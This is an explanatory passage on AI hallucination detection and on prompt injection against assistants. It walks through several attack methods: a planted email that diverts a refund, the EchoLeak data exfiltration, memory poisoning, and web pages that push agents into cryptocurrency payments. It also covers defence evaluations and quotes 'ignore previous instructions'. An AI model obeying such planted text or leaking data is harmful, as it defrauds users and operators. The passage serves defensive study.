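The best-known evidence comes from American law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale asked research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters more than 200 legal questions. These tools retrieve from the companies' own legal databases. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. GPT-4 without retrieval did worse, so retrieval helped, but some sellers had advertised their citations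 as free of hallucination. Because the study tested products from 2024, the figures are weak evidence about the tools lawyers can buy today.

FACTS Search gives newer evidence, though not about law. Its questions require a model to find and combine several facts, such as the birth years of three boxers at the 1960 Olympics. The researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without search. With a search engine, the same model got 60.0% of the remaining questions right, declined 21.5% and got 18.5% wrong. Luck on a second attempt may explain some of the gain, but it can hardly explain most of it. Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8% right and about 12% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 got fewer right, 73.2%, but also fewer wrong, about 10%, because it declined more often. The best score The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 was 85.56%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

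Ordinary news questions may be no easier for AI assistants. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, reports that the European Broadcasting Union found them misrepresenting news content in 45% of the cases it tested. That figure includes faults such as poor sourcing, so it is not comparable with a rate of false statements.

The travel company has an advantage over all these systems because it controls a small collection of documents. It can delete outdated pages and test separately whether the search finds the right passage and whether the model repeats it correctly. If the search fails, a better language model will not fix the problem.

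### Checking each claim against its source

A company can add a second check after the model writes its answer. Software splits the answer into claims and looks up the passage that should support each one. Another model then judges whether the passage supports the claim. The company can delete an unsupported claim, have the first model rewrite the answer or send the case to an employee. If the assistant writes "You have 30 days to cancel, and we refund baggage fees", the second model can accept the first claim and reject the second.

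This method checks output only against the documents supplied, so if the policy page is wrong, output that repeats the error will pass. The checker can also have trouble when support for a claim depends on an exception three paragraphs further down.

Even a good checker raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the refund assistant gives 1,000 answers, and 2% of them, or 20, are false. The checker catches 90% of false answers (its sensitivity) and passes 90% of true ones (its specificity). It catches 18 false answers and misses two, but it also flags 10% of the 980 true answers, which is 98 false alarms. Only about 16% of the 116 answers it flags are false.

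The general formula, with p for the share of answers that are false, is

share of flags that are correct = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The company would need a specificity of about 98.2% for half of the flags in this example to be correct. Raising sensitivity to 100% would barely help, because it would add only two correct flags to the total of 116.

The checker can still be useful. If employees review the 116 flagged answers and correct the 18 false ones, only two false answers remain among 1,000, and employees have read only about an eighth of the total. Blocking every flagged answer automatically would be a mistake, though, because it would withhold 98 good answers to stop 18 false ones.

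Real checkers may fall well short of 90%. If the FACTS judges had the same error rates on these 1,000 answers as they had when compared with human raters, GPT-5 would catch 13 or 14 of the 20 false answers and raise about 268 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash would catch about ten and raise about 163. The FACTS answers are long, and a checker may do better on two-sentence answers about baggage. The company should measure the checker's accuracy on its own transcripts before relying on the results.

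Some tests of professional work now include this kind of check. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, and compares every piece of work with the source documents. A piece that meets all the other criteria still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination.

### Semantic entropy

When there is no source to check an answer against, software can test for hallucination by asking the model the same question again and comparing the answers. A model tends to repeat a fact it has learned, whereas its guesses often vary. Kalai and colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

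Comparing the wording is not enough, because "14 days" and "two weeks" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), published in *Nature*, compare the meaning instead. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second model judges.
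3. Measure how widely the answers spread over the groups.

The measure of spread is entropy, which is zero if all the answers fall into one group and grows as they scatter:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k groups. Suppose a customer asks how long she has to cancel, and the software draws ten answers. If all ten mean 14 days, the entropy is zero. If five mean 14 days, three mean 30 and two mean 7, it is about 1.03. If all ten have different meanings, it reaches its maximum of about 2.30. The company sets an entropy cutoff and sends questions above it to an employee. The researchers also describe a version that weights each answer by the model's probabilities, which can be used when the developer reveals them.

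Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, semantic entropy is higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time on average, compared with about 69% for entropy that ignores meaning and 50% for chance. This signal is useful but far from the 90% sensitivity and specificity in the detector example.

The method cannot detect a falsehood that the model repeats every time. If the search returns an outdated policy page, all ten answers may agree on the old deadline, with an entropy of zero. The method can also flag a harmless question that has several good answers, such as which museum to visit in Lisbon. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, not counting the comparisons between them. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is similar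 but needs less computation.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also try to train the model itself to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. One way is to ask the model each training question many times, find the questions it usually gets wrong, and train it to answer those with "I don't know". Another is to subtract points for wrong answers during training, so that the model no longer benefits from guessing.

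Some of the tendency to decline questions may come from reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reported in 2024 that o1-mini and o1-preview, which spend longer reasoning, declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. OpenAI suggested that the extra reasoning might help a model detect when it lacks the answer. But o4-mini also reasons before answering and declined only 1% of the SimpleQA questions, so reasoning alone does not make a model likely to decline.

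Google's closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, shows much the same contrast as OpenAI's. o4-mini got 20.4% right and about 69% wrong, while GPT-5 mini got 16.0% right and about 16% wrong, and declined the other 67.6%. GPT-5 mini therefore gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer correct ones. Yet when it answered, it was wrong about half the time, so it still answered many questions it should have declined. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention training.

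A newer model may abstain less than its predecessor and give more wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 29.9% of the questions in the same test and got about 37% wrong, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined 14.0% and got about 55% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 also made more errors than GPT-5. Deployers therefore need to measure the error rate again when they upgrade a model, even if the new one does better at most other tasks.

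If the travel company's assistant declines two thirds of questions, as GPT-5 mini did in this deliberately hard test, employees have to answer most of the e-mails themselves. A company should report the share of questions answered next to any error rate, because an assistant that declines every question makes no errors.

### A reported fall from 14.2% to 3.1%

Organisations usually combine several controls and want to know their combined effect. *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, proposes a framework for banks and reports a pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial-risk documents. Under "structured governance", the hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1%, with a p-value below 0.001. If the governance had no effect, fewer than one in a thousand such experiments would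 show a difference at least that large.

The pilot used GPT-4-0613, a fixed version of GPT-4 from June 2023, so changes to the model between the two measurements cannot explain the improvement. However, that model is several generations old, and its errors may be easier to reduce than those that remain in current models.

The abstract does not define a hallucination, identify who judged the output, or specify what the researchers counted. One verdict on each of 100 excerpts would give a whole-number percentage, so the 14.2% figure must come from counting something else, perhaps individual claims or several answers per excerpt. If they counted claims, the p-value depends on how they treated claims from the same excerpt. One misread table can produce five false claims, and a test that treats those as independent errors overstates the strength of the evidence.

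The rate alone also does not show why it fell. The governed system may have made fewer false claims because it checked them, or because it wrote shorter answers and declined more often. To separate these explanations, a bank would need to count the correct claims under both conditions and use judges who did not know which condition produced each answer. It would also need to switch the controls on one at a time, since a single instruction to quote the document might produce the whole effect.

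A pilot of this size also can't show that errors are very rare. If the travel company checked 100 independent answers and found no falsehoods, the true rate could still be about 3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, the company would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, using judges who would notice any that were there.

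## How prompt injection works

Prompt injection requires an attacker, whereas the refund assistant can invent a policy without anyone trying to make it fail. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. This doesn't require a password or access to the company's computers. If the assistant reads e-mail, sending it an e-mail may be enough.

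### One sequence of text

Suppose a customer asks the assistant why her refund is late. Software puts the company's instructions, her question and the e-mails on file about her booking in the context window. These texts come from people with different rights to instruct the assistant. The company sets the refund rules and the customer can ask for a refund under them, but a stranger who sends an e-mail should have no influence over the rules or the request.

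The model receives the company's instructions, the question and the e-mails as one sequence of tokens. In the formula for the probability of an answer, P(answer | c), all three are part of c, so anyone who writes part of c can influence the answer.

The markers that show where each part of a model's input came from are themselves only tokens. Training a model to favour the operator's instructions makes it less likely to follow instructions in an e-mail, but does not guarantee that it will ignore them. A sentence that reads like an instruction can still raise the probability of the tokens that would carry it out.

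### From a planted sentence to a refund

An attack on the refund assistant might go like this:

1. The attacker learns a customer's booking number and sends an e-mail about it to the company's support address. Most of the e-mail is an ordinary complaint, but one sentence tells the assistant to send the refund to the attacker's card.
2. The company's mail filter finds no suspicious link or attachment and delivers the e-mail. Nothing else happens until the customer writes.
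3. The customer asks about her refund. Software searches for her booking number, finds the attacker's e-mail along with the genuine ones, and places them all in the context window.
4. If the planted sentence has enough influence, the model's response includes a refund request with the attacker's card number.
5. The payment system checks that the request has the right format and comes from a program that may issue refunds. It passes both checks, so the system pays.

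The company's payment log then shows a valid request from an authorised program. To find the cause, an employee would have to read everything that was in the context window and notice the sentence.

The attack may well fail the first time, but e-mails cost almost nothing. If each attempt has a probability p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

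1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each malicious e-mail has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A model may reject the same wording every time, but an attacker who sees an attempt fail can change the wording.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The attack above is an indirect injection because the attacker's text sits in content that the model reads. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text to the assistant. A jailbreak instead targets the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

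| Attack | Who writes the text | What the attacker tries to override | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | An attacker using the assistant | The operator's instructions | A customer tells the assistant to ignore the fare rules and refund a non-refundable ticket |
| Indirect injection | An attacker who plants text for the model to read | The operator's or the user's instructions | A stranger's e-mail diverts another customer's refund |
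| Jailbreak | A user | The developer's training to refuse | A user obtains instructions for forging a medical certificate |

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in an indirect injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that companies that confuse the two tend to ignore a risk to their own data, because they think of prompt injection as a way to make a chatbot say something embarrassing and treat it as the model developer's problem.

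Some sources treat jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Google describes direct injection as a user jailbreaking a chatbot, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) lists a well-known ChatGPT jailbreak as a prompt injection. If a vendor claims to block 95% of prompt injections, a travel company should therefore ask which attacks the vendor counted.

### The first demonstrations

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples using OpenAI's GPT-3. He asked the model to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore that request and output a silly phrase instead. GPT-3 output the phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions designed to trick it.

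Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection". He pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a user typed, and he showed that an attacker could make GPT-3 reveal those instructions. A few days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. Twitter users soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

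In all these cases the attacker wrote to the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. In this version, the attacker plants text that someone else's assistant will later retrieve. They built mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older model and gave them tools such as search, e-mail, an address book and a memory. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the web page open in a user's browser.

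In one test, the researchers hid instructions in a page's code that told Bing Chat to obtain the user's real name without raising suspicion. Bing Chat asked about the user's plans and work, and once it had a name, it urged the user to follow a link with the name encoded in it. The model came up with the persuasion itself, as the researchers had specified only the goal. In another test, an e-mail containing planted instructions made a mock assistant forward them to everyone in the address book, so they could spread from one assistant to the next like a computer worm.

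Greshake and colleagues also found that Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak but would accept similar text from a web page, because Microsoft's filter checked only what users typed.

These tests showed that the attacks were possible but did not show how often they would succeed. The mock assistants could not contact real systems, and they read material the researchers had prepared. The researchers' attacks on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, were much less effective in larger programs.

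### Why the fix for SQL injection does not work here

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. A careless programmer may build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form, such as a username. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database may run it and, say, delete a table of customers.

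Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the username separately. Whatever the username contains, the database treats it as a value to look up and never as a command.

Willison hoped that a language model could similarly take instructions through one channel and data through another. One OpenAI model already accepted them separately, but attacks placed in the data still worked. Goodside suggested wrapping the text in quotation marks in a fixed data format, but another developer, Brian Mastenbrook, found wording that seemed to defeat that too. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but not how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added that separate channels looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with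 the current design of language models.

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". In December 2025 the NCSC published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, calls the comparison dangerous. He explains that a database engine processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them separate, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

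David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", an older computer security term for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. The refund assistant fits this description because it is allowed to issue refunds and the person who sent the e-mail is not. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy, for example by making it check who is making the request. But he calls language models "inherently confusable" because they cannot reliably identify whose request they are carrying out. He advises organisations to limit the likelihood and damage of an attack, and says a language model may be the wrong tool for a job that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

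That seems right for current models, although it is a judgement about their design and has not been proven. Models can still differ in how easily they are fooled, and training can help. But a company can greatly reduce the success rate of attacks and still lack the guarantee that a parameterised query provides.

### False facts instead of orders

Research from July 2026 shows that attackers can mislead an AI agent without giving it hidden instructions. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes a paper by researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the company Largosoft. Their attacks falsify a fact that the agent relies on, such as who wrote a comment or which button is which, without changing the user's task.

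Software separates pieces of data with characters such as brackets, quotation marks and line breaks. A conventional program reads these by strict rules, but a language model in effect guesses where one piece ends and the next begins. If an attacker adds similar characters to a product review, the model may treat part of the review as a separate record supplied by the website. The characters don't have to be the correct ones; in the tests, a dollar sign could pass for a quotation mark. Mastenbrook had found much the same weakness in Goodside's quotation marks four years earlier.

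The researchers demonstrated the attack on released products. In one case, a planted review caused a browser agent to click "Buy Now" when it was trying to click "Read More". In another, a comment on a software project appeared to come from one of its maintainers, and a coding agent would run the attacker's command if the programmer approved the step. Asking for approval helped little, since the browser agent's request didn't show which button it was about to click.

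An attacker could try to fool the refund assistant by making a line in an e-mail look like a payment system record showing that the customer had passed an identity check. If this worked, the assistant would apply the refund policy correctly to a false record. This falls outside the strict definition of prompt injection because the model never follows an instruction from the attacker, but it has the same cause, and software that looks only for suspicious instructions can miss it.

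Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four teams broke AI agents in about ten days that July and attributes all four attacks to one flaw. At least one of the attacks looks like it exploited a more conventional flaw. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of nine built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, including tasks that read the user's e-mail and calendar, because Claude's extension did not check whether the click was real. Programmers know how to add such a check, so companies should not classify every security hole in an AI product as prompt injection.

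### What the assistant can reach

If an assistant can only write a summary for the person who asked, an injection can make the summary wrong. The damage can be much greater if the assistant can also send e-mails, run commands or make payments. David C suggests assuming that an attacker who controls the model's output can do whatever the model's tools allow.

For stolen data, Willison names three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

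- The system has access to private data.
- It reads content that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way to send data out.

The last condition is easy to meet by accident. An assistant that can load an image from the web or show the user a link can send data out, because the web address can contain the data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which he had seen such attacks since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's Bard. The vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by blocking the way the data was sent out, so the models may still obey the planted text.

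The refund assistant meets all three conditions even without its payment tool, because it can see bookings, reads strangers' e-mails and writes replies. A planted sentence could make it include one customer's passport number in a reply to another. To steal a refund, an attacker only has to get text in front of an assistant that can make payments. Willison's test is therefore good for data theft, but a company that passes it can still lose money to fraudulent refunds.

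### EchoLeak

The best-documented example of the three conditions is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's e-mails and files. Researchers at Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

The attack begins when the attacker sends an employee an e-mail containing instructions for Copilot. The instructions are worded like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection doesn't flag them. Later the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the e-mail together with internal documents. Copilot follows the e-mail's instructions and writes an answer that includes an image whose web address contains confidential details from those documents. The employee's software automatically tries to load the image, which sends the address and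 the details in it to the attacker.

Microsoft had also restricted which websites Copilot's answers could load images from. The researchers got around this by routing the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list. The planted text included an instruction not to mention the e-mail, so the employee would see at most a broken image. People call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open a link, although she does have to use Copilot.

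In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Ravia (2025) describes how an outsider's e-mail caused the model to use information that only insiders should see. Ravia calls this technique an "LLM scope violation".

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability in May 2025, before Aim Labs published its findings in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstration on a real product, not a known theft. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of an attacker using prompt injection to steal data from a production AI system, which is hard to reconcile with their account that the fix came in time to prevent harm. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products.

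### When an injection outlasts the conversation

An ordinary injection stops working once the attacker's text leaves the context window. But many assistants save notes between conversations, such as a customer's preferences, and software adds those notes to later context windows. In memory poisoning, an injection gets a false statement into the notes, so it can affect conversations that never include the attacker's original text.

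In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on one of their mock assistants that a prompt injection can survive a reset. They exposed the assistant to a planted text that made it save part of the attack in its memory, and then reset it. The assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it followed the attacker's instructions again. The instructions were harmless and only made it talk like a pirate.

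ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* reports that the security company Forcepoint has since tried something similar on a travel assistant. The researchers describe a web page that looks like an advisory about emergency bookings but contains text that visitors can't see. Before the model reads the page, another program converts it to plain text, which removes any sign that some of it was invisible. The assistant then saves the hidden text as a trusted fact. When a user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake booking company.

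The refund assistant might save a note that the attacker's card is the customer's approved card for refunds. Weeks later, the customer could ask for a valid refund and the money would go to the attacker. Deleting the original e-mail would not be enough, because the company would also have to find and delete the note. Retraining the model would not help either, because memory poisoning, unlike poisoned training data, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

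### What attackers have planted on the open web

Google scanned the public web to find out whether anyone was trying these attacks outside research, and published the results in April 2026. The scan used Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Google searched the pages for common phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", then used Gemini to identify text that was suspicious in context and had people review the results. The extra steps were necessary because most pages matching the search were articles about prompt injection.

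Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to influence AI summaries. Some site owners wanted assistants to recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, and one did this by sending them to a page that never finishes loading. A smaller number of injections tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments by individuals. Google found no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

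The number of malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. This is some evidence of growing interest, but the monthly archives vary in size, which could explain part of the increase unless Google adjusted for it.

The lack of sophisticated attacks in the results may also reflect the limits of the search. EchoLeak worked partly because its e-mail avoided the usual phrases, and a search that starts from those phrases would probably miss a web page written the same way. The archive also leaves out most social media, and private e-mail is not on the public web.

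Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one page that gave agents full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and suspected that some attackers were sharing tools.

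*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites trying to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. One site posed as the download page for programming software. Off-screen text contained instructions for AI agents to pay a small licence fee, along with the code to do it. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* adds that Zscaler tried the page on a test agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

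Most of the models did not pay, at least with this page and this agent. But a page costs little to put up and can affect any agent that visits it, so an attacker can profit even if most agents don't pay. Zscaler suspects that the fee of a few dollars was low enough to stay within the spending limits people set for agents. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount on the page, so there is no confirmed victim.

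In August Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

### A confirmed loss

In May 2026, an attacker took money from a cryptocurrency wallet set up for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service with its own AI agent, had created the wallet automatically. According to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet, and Grok's account on X controlled it entirely. A post from Grok could therefore move the money.

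BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible, which unlocked its transfer tools. The attacker then sent Grok a message in Morse code on X, and the two systems transferred 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

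The attack was direct for Grok, because the attacker wrote to it, and indirect for Bankr's agent, which acted on what Grok posted. Grok was a confused deputy in David C's sense, because it had authority over a wallet and the attacker did not. The gift also let the attacker expand what the system could do before giving it any instructions. A company that reviews its assistant's permissions only at launch would miss such a change.

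Bankr says about 80% of the money has come back. The rest, roughly $30,000 to $40,000 at the OECD's valuation, was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported the theft.

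## Defences against prompt injection and how they fare

Nobody has found a way to make a language model ignore every planted instruction. Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, and companies can add filters or limit what the system can do when an attacker fools the model. These defences all stop many attacks, but how many depends heavily on whether attackers can adapt and how often they can try.

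### Training a model to rank instructions

A typical ranking puts the model developer's rules first, the operator's instructions second and the user's requests third. Text that arrives through a tool, such as an e-mail or a web page, has no authority. OpenAI calls its version the instruction hierarchy and has trained it into models such as gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download. If an e-mail contains an instruction to pay a different card, the refund assistant should treat it as part of the e-mail's contents and carry on with the customer's request.

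To teach this, a developer creates practice cases in which an e-mail contains both booking details that the model needs and a planted instruction. Refusing to read the e-mail would be a mistake, because the model could not then help the customer. Researchers have tried several training methods:

- StruQ trains the model to give the same answer that it gave when the e-mail was clean.
- Meta-SecAlign uses pairs of answers, one that serves the user and one that serves the attacker, and makes the first more probable relative to the second.
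- In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task repeatedly and earns a reward of u × (1 − a). Here u is 1 if it finishes the user's task and 0 if not, and a is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 if not.

The last method gives a reward of zero both to a model that obeys the attacker and to one that stops halfway out of caution, so the reward does not show which mistake to correct. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such training can reduce a model's ability to complete ordinary tasks. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on two collections of attacks. The model completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning, and 15% to 16% after training on clean answers.

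*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to search automatically for attacks that work on its other models, so that OpenAI can fix the weaknesses before release.

Companies that cannot train a model sometimes change the prompt instead. "Spotlighting" marks the boundaries of outside text, and "sandwiching" repeats the user's request after that text.

### Filters around the model

A filter is a separate program that checks text going into or out of the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Most filters are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. The filter gives each text a score and blocks any that score above a threshold the company chooses.

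Filters are easy to add because they don't require changes to the main model. But a filter usually removes the whole e-mail, including the booking details the assistant needs. It can also miss an attack that resembles ordinary business, as Microsoft's filter did with EchoLeak.

MELON, a more elaborate defence, checks the agent's tool calls by running the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the documents. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the user's request probably did not cause it, so MELON treats the call as the result of planted text.

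Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier called PromptGuard 2 with a program that audits the agent's behaviour. VentureBeat reports that together they cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo, a public test for agents, from 17.6% to 1.75%.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues took a different approach in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, limits what an attacker can achieve after fooling a model. Suppose a customer asks for a refund because the airline cancelled her flight, and the e-mails on file include one from an attacker. CaMeL would handle her request in four steps:

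1. **Plan.** One model reads the company's instructions and the customer's request but none of the e-mails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the booking, finds the cancellation date in the airline's e-mail, checks the policy and pays the refund. This fixes the sequence of actions.
2. **Read.** When the program needs a fact from an e-mail, a second model reads the e-mail and returns the fact. This model has no tools. A planted instruction can make it return the wrong date but cannot make it issue a payment.
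3. **Label.** The software that runs the program records where each value came from. A date from an e-mail keeps that label, and so does anything the program calculates from it.
4. **Check.** Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the company's policy. The policy might require the card number to come from the booking record. If the number came from an e-mail, the software refuses to pay.

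The last check is ordinary code, so it works even if neither model detects the attack. It should also help against false facts, because the software still labels a line in an e-mail as e-mail even if the model mistakes it for a record from the payment system.

CaMeL's protection depends on how well people write its policy. If the company forgets to restrict the source of the card number, CaMeL may pay the attacker. The policy also cannot show that an e-mail from an approved source is true. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some features of Python make plans hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It recommends a simpler language built for security.

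CaMeL also works poorly when the right actions depend on a document's contents. If a customer writes "do whatever the airline's e-mail asks", the first model cannot write a complete plan without reading the e-mail.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers designers a simpler test. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes input that an attacker could have written.
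- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which is a test for data theft, but also covers actions such as payments. The refund assistant has all three, so the travel company could let it draft refunds for an employee to issue, or let it issue refunds but block it from reading strangers' e-mails.

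Agents with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent that reads web pages and private bookings but cannot act might tell a customer to ring a fraudster's number. An agent without access to anything private might still post an attacker's message in public.

Defences can also fail across sessions, because an agent can save a poisoned note in one session and act on it in the next. The company therefore has to treat saved notes as untrusted input too. Human approval helps only if the person can see what the agent is about to do, and the browser agent asked for approval without showing which button it would click.

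### Results against known attacks

AgentDojo, a test from researchers at ETH Zurich, simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. An agent receives a task from a user and comes across data containing an attack. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task.

He and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare defences on the same model, Qwen3-4B. They ran five kinds of pre-written attack, each on 420 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's task, and gave the agent 97 tasks without an attack.

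| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | User's task completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE (training) | 0.5% | 57.9% | 64.9% |

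CaMeL cut successful attacks by about 95%. Without attacks, the agent running on one model completed 56 of the 97 tasks with CaMeL and 60 without it. On the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, it completed one more task with CaMeL than without, so the drop on the first model may be partly chance. The drop under attack is clearer, since the agent completed fewer tasks with CaMeL on both models.

These are small models that fail many tasks even when nobody attacks them, so the results may not carry over to large commercial models. PIPETTE, the most successful defence in the table, is He and colleagues' own system.

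### Attackers who adapt

Pre-written attacks are a weak test, because a developer can train a model to resist them without making it resist new ones. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts to get past a particular defence.

In early 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much more often new attacks can succeed than existing ones. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had held back. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

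Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, ran a much broader test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

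Spotlighting and sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96% and succeeded against StruQ in every case. Three commercial or open filters, including PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, while PIGuard let through 71%. MELON failed 76% of the time, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

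The automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These conditions favoured the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and, for the filters, could see the score each attempt received. Someone e-mailing the travel company would usually have much less information, so the company should not expect nine in ten malicious e-mails to succeed. But a vendor's near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that its product will resist an attacker who has studied it.

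CaMeL was not among the twelve defences the researchers attacked. Five of them had also helped design CaMeL, so it would be useful for an independent team to attack it with the same effort.

### Training on more attacks

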